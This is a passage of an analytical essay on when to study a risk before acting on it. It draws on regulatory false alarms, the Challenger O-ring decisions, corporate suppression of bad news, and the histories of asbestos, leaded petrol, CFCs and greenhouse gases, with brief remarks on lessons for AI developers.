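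Officials may ignore a call for immediate action, just as they may ignore a study. If there is an even chance that they would follow the call, its expected loss rises to 17.5, and studying first is better whenever *q* exceeds about 0.23. Someone who argues that officials will ignore research should therefore explain why they would be more likely to follow a demand to act today.

If the study takes so long that 50 units of the harm become unavoidable, studying first costs 21 − 7*q* and is better than acting now only if *q* is above about 0.86.

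Ball and Wildavsky would probably question the assumption that acting now removes the risk. If the early measure has only an even chance of working, acting now costs 25, which is worse than doing nothing. A study that also showed how to make the measure work would then be worth its cost if *q* were above about 0.07. Their position is therefore strongest where nobody knows a good remedy, and weakest where a remedy exists and the harm is growing.

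### Counting the false alarms

The case for studying a risk before acting on it would be stronger if governments often regulated dangers that turned out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases. Their chapter appeared in a European Environment Agency collection mostly about hazards that governments neglected despite early warnings. An earlier volume's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones.

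Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. To count one as a false positive, they required that a government had acted against a suspected risk, and that later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and then on journal articles. The list at the end of their chapter gives these totals:

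| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

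They conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Four false positives in 88 cases is under 5%, but that percentage depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If governments had regulated all of those and every one proved harmless, there would be 36 false positives, or 41%. That is an extreme assumption, but people who want to study a risk first worry about these cases, in which a government may act before anyone knows whether the danger exists.

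The review also can't show how often precaution is mistaken, because its cases came from critics' complaints and not from a list of all precautionary rules. If the critics chose their examples carelessly, as their inclusion of acid rain and global warming suggests, the result reflects their choices more than regulators' decisions. The review also cannot include a medicine that a company never developed because the rules made it too expensive, since nobody is likely to complain about a medicine that never existed. Wildavsky thought such losses were among the main harms of precaution.

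Cox (2007) criticised the classification in *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the review. He argued that it labels many highly uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating a regulator's cautious upper estimate as the true value, or a statistical association as proof of causation. One of the 28 "real" risks is the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration classes as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their verdicts for others to check.

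A different sample has a much higher proportion of mistakes. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine *Resources* of a book by Allan Mazur, reports that he examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. But he counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, so the two results are compatible if regulators ignore most of the bad warnings. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often right than those from government agents or campaigners, and that heavy publicity made no difference to whether a warning was right.

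The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme is an example of the harm a false alarm can cause. In January of that year twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain was similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The disease appeared to be more common among vaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid $83 million in compensation, but the epidemic never came.

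One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. A few officials discussed this during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine once people were falling ill would take too long to prevent enough of the harm. They may have been right, but the full meeting never really debated the option.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. A government can make good decisions and still have a high rate of false alarms. If it faced 100 separate risks like the invented one and acted against all of them, about 80 of its actions would be unnecessary. But it would spend 1,500, whereas ignoring all 100 would cost about 2,000. Judging whether a government is too cautious therefore requires knowing how much each kind of mistake costs, as well as how many it makes.

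Sometimes a government can reduce a suspected risk without a ban. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban might have prevented some cancers and caused some fatal food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the harmful compounds.

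### When uncertainty is for sale

The argument for studying first assumes that the people who ask for research want the answer. By the early 1950s, large studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American cigarette companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers disputing the evidence and promising to pay for more research. They kept calling the question open for decades. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in an internal memo in 1969.

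The companies gained from every year that governments waited for more evidence. In terms of the invented example, they were keeping *q* close to zero while prolonging the study. The research they funded could be sound and still help delay action, as long as it left some question open.

Hansen and Tickner report that leaked documents show other regulated businesses recruiting reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if somebody linked their products to a hazard. They suggest this could explain why critics of regulation have named so many false alarms that turned out not to be false. This is plausible, but the review does not trace any of the 84 rejected cases to such a campaign.

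Many people who ask for more study have no commercial interest in the outcome. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes some of the opposition to precaution to scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that one thing causes another. Public agencies also have reason to hesitate, because once they acknowledge a danger, people expect them to act and may ask why they didn't act earlier.

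One way to tell the difference is to ask what finding, by what date, would be enough to act on. When Ball opposed SB 1047, he had not said what would change his mind, and few researchers could. But about a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through problems step by step, and it convinced him that AI was advancing faster than he had assumed. Partly for that reason, he supported SB 53, a narrower California bill, in 2025.

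## Why organisations failed to act on warnings they had recorded

People may fail to act on a recorded danger because of how someone described it, how others read the description, or who had the authority to respond. These explanations are easier to separate within a single organisation, where investigators can sometimes compare what people wrote with what they decided. The case of the space shuttle *Challenger* is unusually well documented.

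On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced the joint problem back nine years.

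### Damage to a seal, flight after flight

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster casing with pressurised water to test its strength. Engineers had expected the pressure to tighten the joints, but it opened them slightly, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1978 he wrote in a memo, which his branch chief signed, that the joint had to seal properly to prevent "catastrophic failure". They sent a stronger memo a year later. Investigators found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

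The shuttle first flew in 1981, and engineers inspected the boosters after the crews recovered them from the sea.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight review |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged primary rings in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot had passed primary rings and heat had reached a backup ring | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
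| April 1985 | One primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | Formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction six times |

The limit of 0.090 inches was Thiokol's calculated estimate of the most that a jet of gas could remove from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held, which left a margin of about 5%, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. But the calculation assumed that the primary ring had sealed. The ring from April 1985 had not sealed, and it lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. It came from a joint at the booster's nozzle, and managers kept trusting the same kind of calculation for the field joints, which connect the booster's segments.

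One of the safety checks made the damage more common. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew that the holes contributed to the erosion, but they kept the higher pressure because the putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures.

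### A restriction that never stopped a launch

NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1980 it listed the booster joints as having a backup, although according to the entry, nobody knew whether the backup would work once pressure in the motor had passed 40% of its maximum. Marshall corrected the classification in December 1982, writing that NASA could lose the shuttle and its crew if the primary ring leaked. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so an official signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

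The corrected entry was clear, but several managers told the Presidential Commission that they had still believed the joint had a working backup in all but extreme cases. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall also kept the old classification. Rewriting the entry would probably not have helped, because these managers trusted their own understanding of the joint over what the entry said.

After engineers examined the ring that had never sealed, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, imposed a "launch constraint" in July 1985. Under Marshall's definition, somebody had to resolve the problem, or give sufficient reason to think it would not recur, before the shuttle flew. Mulloy took this to mean presenting the data at each flight review and checking that the damage was still within past experience. He could waive his own constraint, and did so for six flights in a row. Senior officials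 above Marshall did not know the constraint existed.

Some of the evidence did not reach those officials. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol noted in an 18-page briefing that low temperatures made leaks more likely. By the time the top-level review met in February, someone had reduced the briefing to a one-page chart with no mention of temperature.

In August 1985, NASA headquarters received a detailed history of the seal damage. The Presidential Commission thought it was detailed enough to require repairs before another flight. The presenters had recommended working faster on a new seal but had also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, which headquarters could easily take as approval.

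Three weeks earlier the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his vice president that a failure could cause "loss of human life". The company set up a team to redesign the seal, but it struggled to get help from other departments. In October one of the company's managers, Robert Ebeling, complained, "We are creating more instructional paper than engineering data." He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but later admitted that he had not told the right people.

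In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request later explained why: "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake and the reason the constraint did not come up in *Challenger*'s flight review, but the main review was held eight days before the entry.

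### The evening before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed because the rubber O-rings had to seal the booster joints within a fraction of a second, and cold rubber is stiff. In a bench test in early 1985, they had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

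According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida began a conference call at about 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the rings would be colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April.

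Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked. Another participant pointed out that soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at 53°F to 75°F, and found no pattern. They should have included the undamaged flights. Engineers had found damage in the field joints after all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

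The comparison slightly overstates the engineers' case, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure in the field joints. Among the 15 flights after that change, damage occurred on all four cold flights and two of the eleven warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of this pattern would be about 1 in 90, so the evidence is still strong. Everyone on the call could have worked this out from Thiokol's records.

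Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers returned to the call and recommended launching. The Presidential Commission concluded that they had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

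Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening the engineers were instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, which nobody could do. The same data could support a launch or a delay, depending on which of the two Thiokol had to prove.

The joint was at about 31°F the next morning. Neither the two most senior officials in the launch decision nor the launch director knew of the engineers' objections. The launch director testified that he would have refused to launch below 53°F if he had known.

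### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought the *Challenger* disaster was a case of misconduct, in which managers under pressure had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. She checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures and, thirteen months into the project, discovered that the managers had followed the rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She abandoned her hypothesis and spent years reconstructing how NASA had made decisions about the boosters since 1977. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident was a mistake.

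She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a known anomaly because nothing has yet gone wrong. The joint's designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. When some did, engineers analysed the damage, made a repair and flew again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Each new case of damage looked tolerable because people compared it with the last one and no longer with the original design.

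The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards a little after each lucky escape. Vaughan rejected the comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that people believed it was safe to fly because of engineering analysis and the later successful flights.

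Feynman was right that the run of safe flights could not show that the risk was low. If every flight had a 4% chance of ending in disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 38% of the time. But Vaughan is probably right that the managers did not think they were gambling, since they had calculations and test results as well as the flight record.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. The Presidential Commission thought senior officials would probably have stopped the launch if they had known about the objections, which suggests that NASA needed better reporting. But if people throughout the programme had learned to accept the damage, as Vaughan argues, senior officials might have accepted it too, even with better reporting. The August 1985 briefing supports Vaughan's explanation, because headquarters received the history of the damage and the flights continued. But Boisjoly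 and Ebeling had not come to see the damage as normal, so her explanation fits the managers better than it fits some of the engineers closest to the joint.

In 2003 foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and struck its wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The investigators' report echoed the findings on *Challenger*. Vaughan wrote a chapter of it, and NASA then asked for her advice on changing the organisation. A woman in tears told her at a NASA lunch in Washington that she couldn't believe "we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine.

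Turner (1978) described disasters as incubating over long periods. *Challenger*'s incubation would have lasted from the pressure test of 1977 until the launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, mentions that organisations with unusually good safety records treat near misses as information about the state of the system, which is one way to interrupt incubation. By that standard, the ring that failed to seal in April 1985 was a warning that the joint might soon kill somebody, even though the backup had held.

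### A bank and a social network

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank, in 2023 also followed an internal warning. The bank held a large portfolio of bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that costs $100 and pays $2 a year is worth only about $77 if new bonds pay 5%. A bank that can hold the bond for ten years will get its $100 back, but it may have to sell at a loss if customers want their money sooner.

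The bank's risk department ran a stress test, which estimates how an organisation would cope with bad conditions, and found that higher interest rates would hurt the bond portfolio. Kroll and colleagues recount that the department then changed the model's core assumptions about how interest rates affect the income a bank earns from deposits. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

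An analyst may have good reasons to change an assumption, such as new figures showing that customers are slow to move their savings, but looking for those reasons only after an unwelcome result is suspicious. One test is whether the department would have questioned the same assumption if the original result had been reassuring. Kroll and colleagues blame the pursuit of short-term profit and a culture that rejected information threatening growth. NASA managers raised the amount of damage they would accept, whereas the people responsible for measuring the bank's risk changed the measurement, so anyone who read only the revised result would have had less reason to worry.

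Researchers at Facebook, now called Meta, studied how its products affected people. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified in 2021 that they had found Instagram's engagement algorithms significantly affected mental health, particularly among teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored the findings. Kroll and colleagues connect this with a culture that discouraged bad news. The company's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News".

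Haugen's testimony is better evidence that the research existed than of why the company responded as it did, because a former employee can usually describe only what she saw. Explaining the company's response would require knowing which product changes the researchers proposed, who rejected them and why. The *Challenger* investigators could answer such questions because they had the power to demand every relevant document and to question the people who had made the decisions.

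### When a finding becomes evidence

A written finding can help people harmed by a company show in court that it knew about the danger. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody write the finding down, or do the study at all. The sociologist Linsey McGoey has written about this sort of avoidance as strategic ignorance. Michael Power described professionals who write vaguely to avoid blame. Strategic ignorance goes further, because the document is never written.

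Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a feature of its app harms children. A study would cost $1 million, and removing a harmful feature would cost $20 million in lost sales. If the feature is harmful and the company has never studied it, courts will award $10 million in damages. If the company has studied the feature and kept it anyway, they will award $50 million.

Without the study, the company expects to lose 0.3 × 10, or $3 million. With it, the company would remove a harmful feature to avoid the larger damages, so it expects to lose 1 + 0.3 × 20, or $7 million. Skipping the study therefore saves it $4 million. The heavier penalty for knowing was meant to punish callous companies, but here it discourages the study that would lead the company to remove a harmful feature.

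The calculation changes if courts also punish companies for what they should have known. If damages for an unstudied harm were $40 million, the expected cost of staying ignorant would be $12 million, and the company would do the study. *Challenger*'s investigators similarly concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre.

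Fear of a later inquiry can also make people speak up. While Thiokol's managers were talking privately, Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, told NASA that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. Mulloy and his NASA colleagues had the same reason to be afraid but did not change their minds.

### Six lessons and a claim about documents

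Kroll and colleagues use cases like these to list six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn.

| Unlearned lesson | Earlier example | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| People underestimate risk | *Challenger* | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies see themselves as racing |
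| Managers discourage bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings go through lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe parts can form an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters around a model |
| Designers shift responsibility to users | Uber's self-driving car crash | A human in the loop takes the blame |

They argue that documents "can do very little on their own" and become crucial only as part of how people make decisions, investigate incidents and plan. They also say that a large number of irrelevant and incorrect documents can be worse than none, and that researchers still need to test the common assumption that documents describing datasets and models improve safety.

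The *Challenger* disaster shows that an organisation can use its risk documents to make decisions and still repeatedly make the wrong ones. NASA's documents were part of a process with several levels of review, a tracking system and signed certificates for every flight. In using these documents to make decisions, people came to treat the O-ring damage as an accepted risk.

Elsewhere, Kroll and colleagues argue for a stricter condition. Permission to raise a concern is not enough, in their view, and the organisation must have agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, so that nobody can reargue it each time. Some software companies apply this principle through error budgets, which they use to delay new features when a service has failed too often. NASA's launch constraint looked similar, but Mulloy could and did reconsider it before each flight.

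Appointing an official critic is a weaker remedy. In experiments with teams, devil's advocates had little effect when their colleagues could tell the dissent was not genuine. Boisjoly's dissent was genuine, and he had photographs of the soot, but he had no power to stop the launch.

### Warnings that no accident followed

After a disaster, investigators usually find warnings in the files. They rarely look for similar warnings about parts that never failed. Suppose an agency has 500 open safety problems, five of which will each cause an accident this year. Its engineers mark 50 as urgent, including four of those five. Investigators will find that 80% of the accidents were preceded by an urgent warning. But only 8% of the urgent warnings will be followed by an accident, and a manager reading all 50 in January could not tell which four.

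Kroll and colleagues write that the risks behind famous catastrophes were well known in advance, but they chose those cases because a catastrophe had happened. Plenty of companies rush their work and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster, and nobody can say how much these habits raise the risk without counting those companies too. Kroll and colleagues also suggest that designers who foresaw a failure would probably have redesigned the system, but in *Challenger*'s case, some engineers did foresee the failure and asked for a redesign.

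NASA's managers had many other things to worry about. The official who signed the waiver in 1983 told the Presidential Commission that people in the programme had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things". Engineers found signs of heat on at least one O-ring after 12 of the 15 flights before *Challenger*. All 12 crews returned safely, so anyone who had predicted a disaster each time would have been wrong.

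Hindsight makes the Challenger accident look more certain than it was, but some of the criticism doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. A reviewer in December 1985 could have seen that O-ring erosion had exceeded the calculated maximum, that the backup seal was unreliable, and that the person responsible for the schedule could waive the launch restriction. Before the launch, engineers also recommended against flying in such cold weather.

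A warning with an 8% chance of being right can still be worth following if the precaution causes little disruption. Mulloy was thinking of a permanent rule against flying below 53°F, which could have grounded the shuttle for months. But in the first telephone call that evening, Thiokol's staff had asked only to delay the launch until noon or the afternoon.

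## Why some hazards studied for years were controlled and others were not

NASA and its contractor could have redesigned *Challenger*'s booster joint themselves, but no single organisation could have taken asbestos out of buildings or lead out of petrol, or stopped the release of gases that thin the ozone layer or warm the climate. Firms in many countries made or used these substances, and most of the people who warned about them worked elsewhere. Governments took 13 years to agree on controls for ozone-depleting gases and about a century for others, and greenhouse gas emissions are still rising.

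The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos and damage to the ozone layer. Its editors wanted to know whether governments could have acted sooner and at a lower cost to society. The agency's second volume, published in 2013, includes chapters on leaded petrol and climate change.

| Hazard | First credible warning | What people knew then | Effective control | Years between |
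|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898, a factory inspector's report | The dust injured workers' lungs, but nobody had counted the deaths | 1999, a ban on all types | 101 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, a US government conference | The additive had killed workers who made it, but its effect on the public was unknown | 2021, the last country stopped selling it for road vehicles | 96 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, a paper by Molina and Rowland | Calculations predicted a loss of ozone that nobody had observed | 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which governments later tightened | 13 |
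| Greenhouse gases | 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences report | Models predicted about 3°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled | None by 2026 | 47 so far |

The delays in the last column run to different kinds of endpoint. The asbestos ban covers one country, the end of leaded petrol covers every country, and the Montreal Protocol began a phase-out that lasted until 2010. If the endpoint were the worldwide end of production or sale, the delay would still be by far the shortest for the main ozone-depleting chemicals, at about 36 years, compared with 96 for leaded petrol. For asbestos it would be 128 years so far, and mines still produce more than a million tonnes a year.

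### A century of warnings about asbestos

*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, traces the British warnings to Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 she reported that asbestos dust had damaged workers' lungs and that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said ten people had been working in his room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive.

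Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906. He added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to control the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. By 1918, however, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

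In 1930, two government inspectors carried out the first proper survey of asbestos workers, examining 363 of them. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the share rose to 66% among those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. These figures were probably too low because the inspectors examined only people still well enough to work. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations the next year. *Too little, too late*, an article on those regulations, describes broad agreement among historians that the rules arrived long after people understood the hazard.

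The regulations had little effect. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. The regulations covered parts of manufacturing but not the riskier work of people who used the product, such as the laggers who insulated pipes.

Meanwhile, doctors found that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory owned by Turner Brothers had ten times the usual rate of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced all but two to contact with asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children.

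Britain's new asbestos limits in 1969 did not account for both cancers. They did not prevent asbestosis either. A later estimate was that one worker in ten would develop it at the permitted level. The Independent reports that the limits rested on a single study by Turner & Newall, the parent company, and that one of the men who did it later admitted it was inadequate.

A British government committee recommended stricter controls on asbestos in 1979. Ministers put its recommendations into effect only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos plant for a few months. The government banned the last legal type of asbestos in 1999. About 5,000 people a year in Britain still die from past exposure, because mesothelioma takes about 40 years to appear.

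The long delay between exposure and disease also made the hazard easier to dispute. Suppose a factory cut its dust in 1935, and lung cancer takes 25 years to develop. A researcher in 1955 could show that the old dust had caused cancer, but hardly anyone had breathed only the cleaner air for long enough to fall ill. Managers could say the danger was over. By the time researchers had evidence about the 1935 conditions, managers would have cut the dust again and could repeat the argument. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". It weakens the case for studying a hazard before controlling it, since each study takes decades.

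Factory workers also underestimated the danger of asbestos because they judged it by the colleagues who had survived, overlooking those it had killed. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers told him about retired colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years there and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Deane had described the same mistake in 1898 and explained that only comparative death statistics could correct it.

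The Dutch government banned asbestos in 1993, but an earlier ban could have saved many lives. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, when most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases of illness. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, but the estimate is plausible given how much asbestos builders installed between 1965 and 1993.

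### Leaded petrol and the catalytic converter

In the early 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went into convulsions, and five died. The US Surgeon General called a conference the following May. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

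A committee of experts then examined 252 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban and recommended that the government continue the research. The government did not, and for about forty years the companies that profited from the additive paid for most of the studies. This case supports the complaint that further study delays action, although the delay came from the government's failure to do the research.

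The move away from leaded petrol began in the United States in the 1970s. Carmakers had to reduce other exhaust pollutants and chose to use catalytic converters. Lead ruins a converter, so most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. Regulators also cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol to protect health. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, which is unusually direct evidence that a control worked.

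Poorer countries took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021), 117 countries still used it less than twenty years before its use ended worldwide. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign in partnership with governments and companies. Ipieca, an oil industry association, was a founding member of the partnership, according to its *The global end of leaded petrol* (2021). Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that most of Africa had stopped using the fuel by 2006 and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007. Algeria ran out of its last stocks in July 2021.

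UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) claims that the end of leaded petrol will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. This must be a modelled estimate for the worldwide phase-out, since ending sales in Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, could not prevent so many deaths. Some exposure continues. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that soils and sediments still contain a lot of lead.

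### A treaty for the ozone layer and none that works for the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed this damage to the ozone.

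In 1985 British scientists reported that a deep hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica each spring. Researchers were still debating its cause in September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Measurements from aircraft that autumn largely settled the question. Governments then turned the cut into a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

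By 2022 countries had eliminated about 99% of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. The treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The 50% cut in the original agreement would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine, so it mattered a great deal that governments could tighten the treaty without negotiating a new one.

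Climate scientists gave a clear warning at about the same time. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by about 3°C, within a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same best estimate, with a narrower likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. By then, research had also shown that warming was under way.

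Emissions kept growing. Burning fossil fuels and making cement released about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1979. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, put the 2025 figure at 38.1 billion tonnes, a record. UNEP estimated that all greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3% more than the year before. Some governments have made large cuts. Britain, for example, has cut the emissions produced on its territory by about half since 1990. World emissions would probably be higher without any climate policy, but the hazard depends on the world total, which is still rising.

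### Six explanations and four cases

The next table lists six possible reasons why governments controlled some hazards sooner than others. The entries are judgements, and a historian of any one case might qualify them.

| Possible explanation | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the science at the time of control | High for decades | High | Disputed in 1987 | High, without control |
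| Substitutes | For most uses by the 1970s | For new cars by 1975 | For spray cans, but not yet for most refrigerators | For much electricity and road transport |
| Producers | Few, with cartels | Few | Few | Many, and very powerful |
| Tracing an illness or loss to a company | Often possible | Very hard | Practically impossible | Practically impossible |
| Liability | Heavy but late | Little | Little | Little so far |
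| Enforcement | Weak for decades | Fairly easy at refineries | Trade limits and monitoring | Weak |

Scientific certainty can help get a hazard controlled, but it was not enough for asbestos or the climate. British officials knew in 1930 that two-thirds of long-serving asbestos workers had a serious lung disease, yet Britain did not control asbestos long before governments controlled CFCs. The governments that met in Montreal had no comparable count of people harmed by CFCs. Certainty helped later, when they tightened the treaty after learning what had caused the ozone hole. Companies can also make a question look unsettled, as the tobacco industry did.

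The availability of substitutes explains more, although asbestos still had defenders years after a substitute was in use. Oil refineries in the United States were using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1967, *The Lancet* still argued that outlawing asbestos in all circumstances would be "ludicrous" because it could save more lives than it endangered. The journal was right that asbestos had prevented deaths from fire, but Gee and Greenberg object that it underestimated asbestos disease and offered little evidence that other materials could not provide the same protection.

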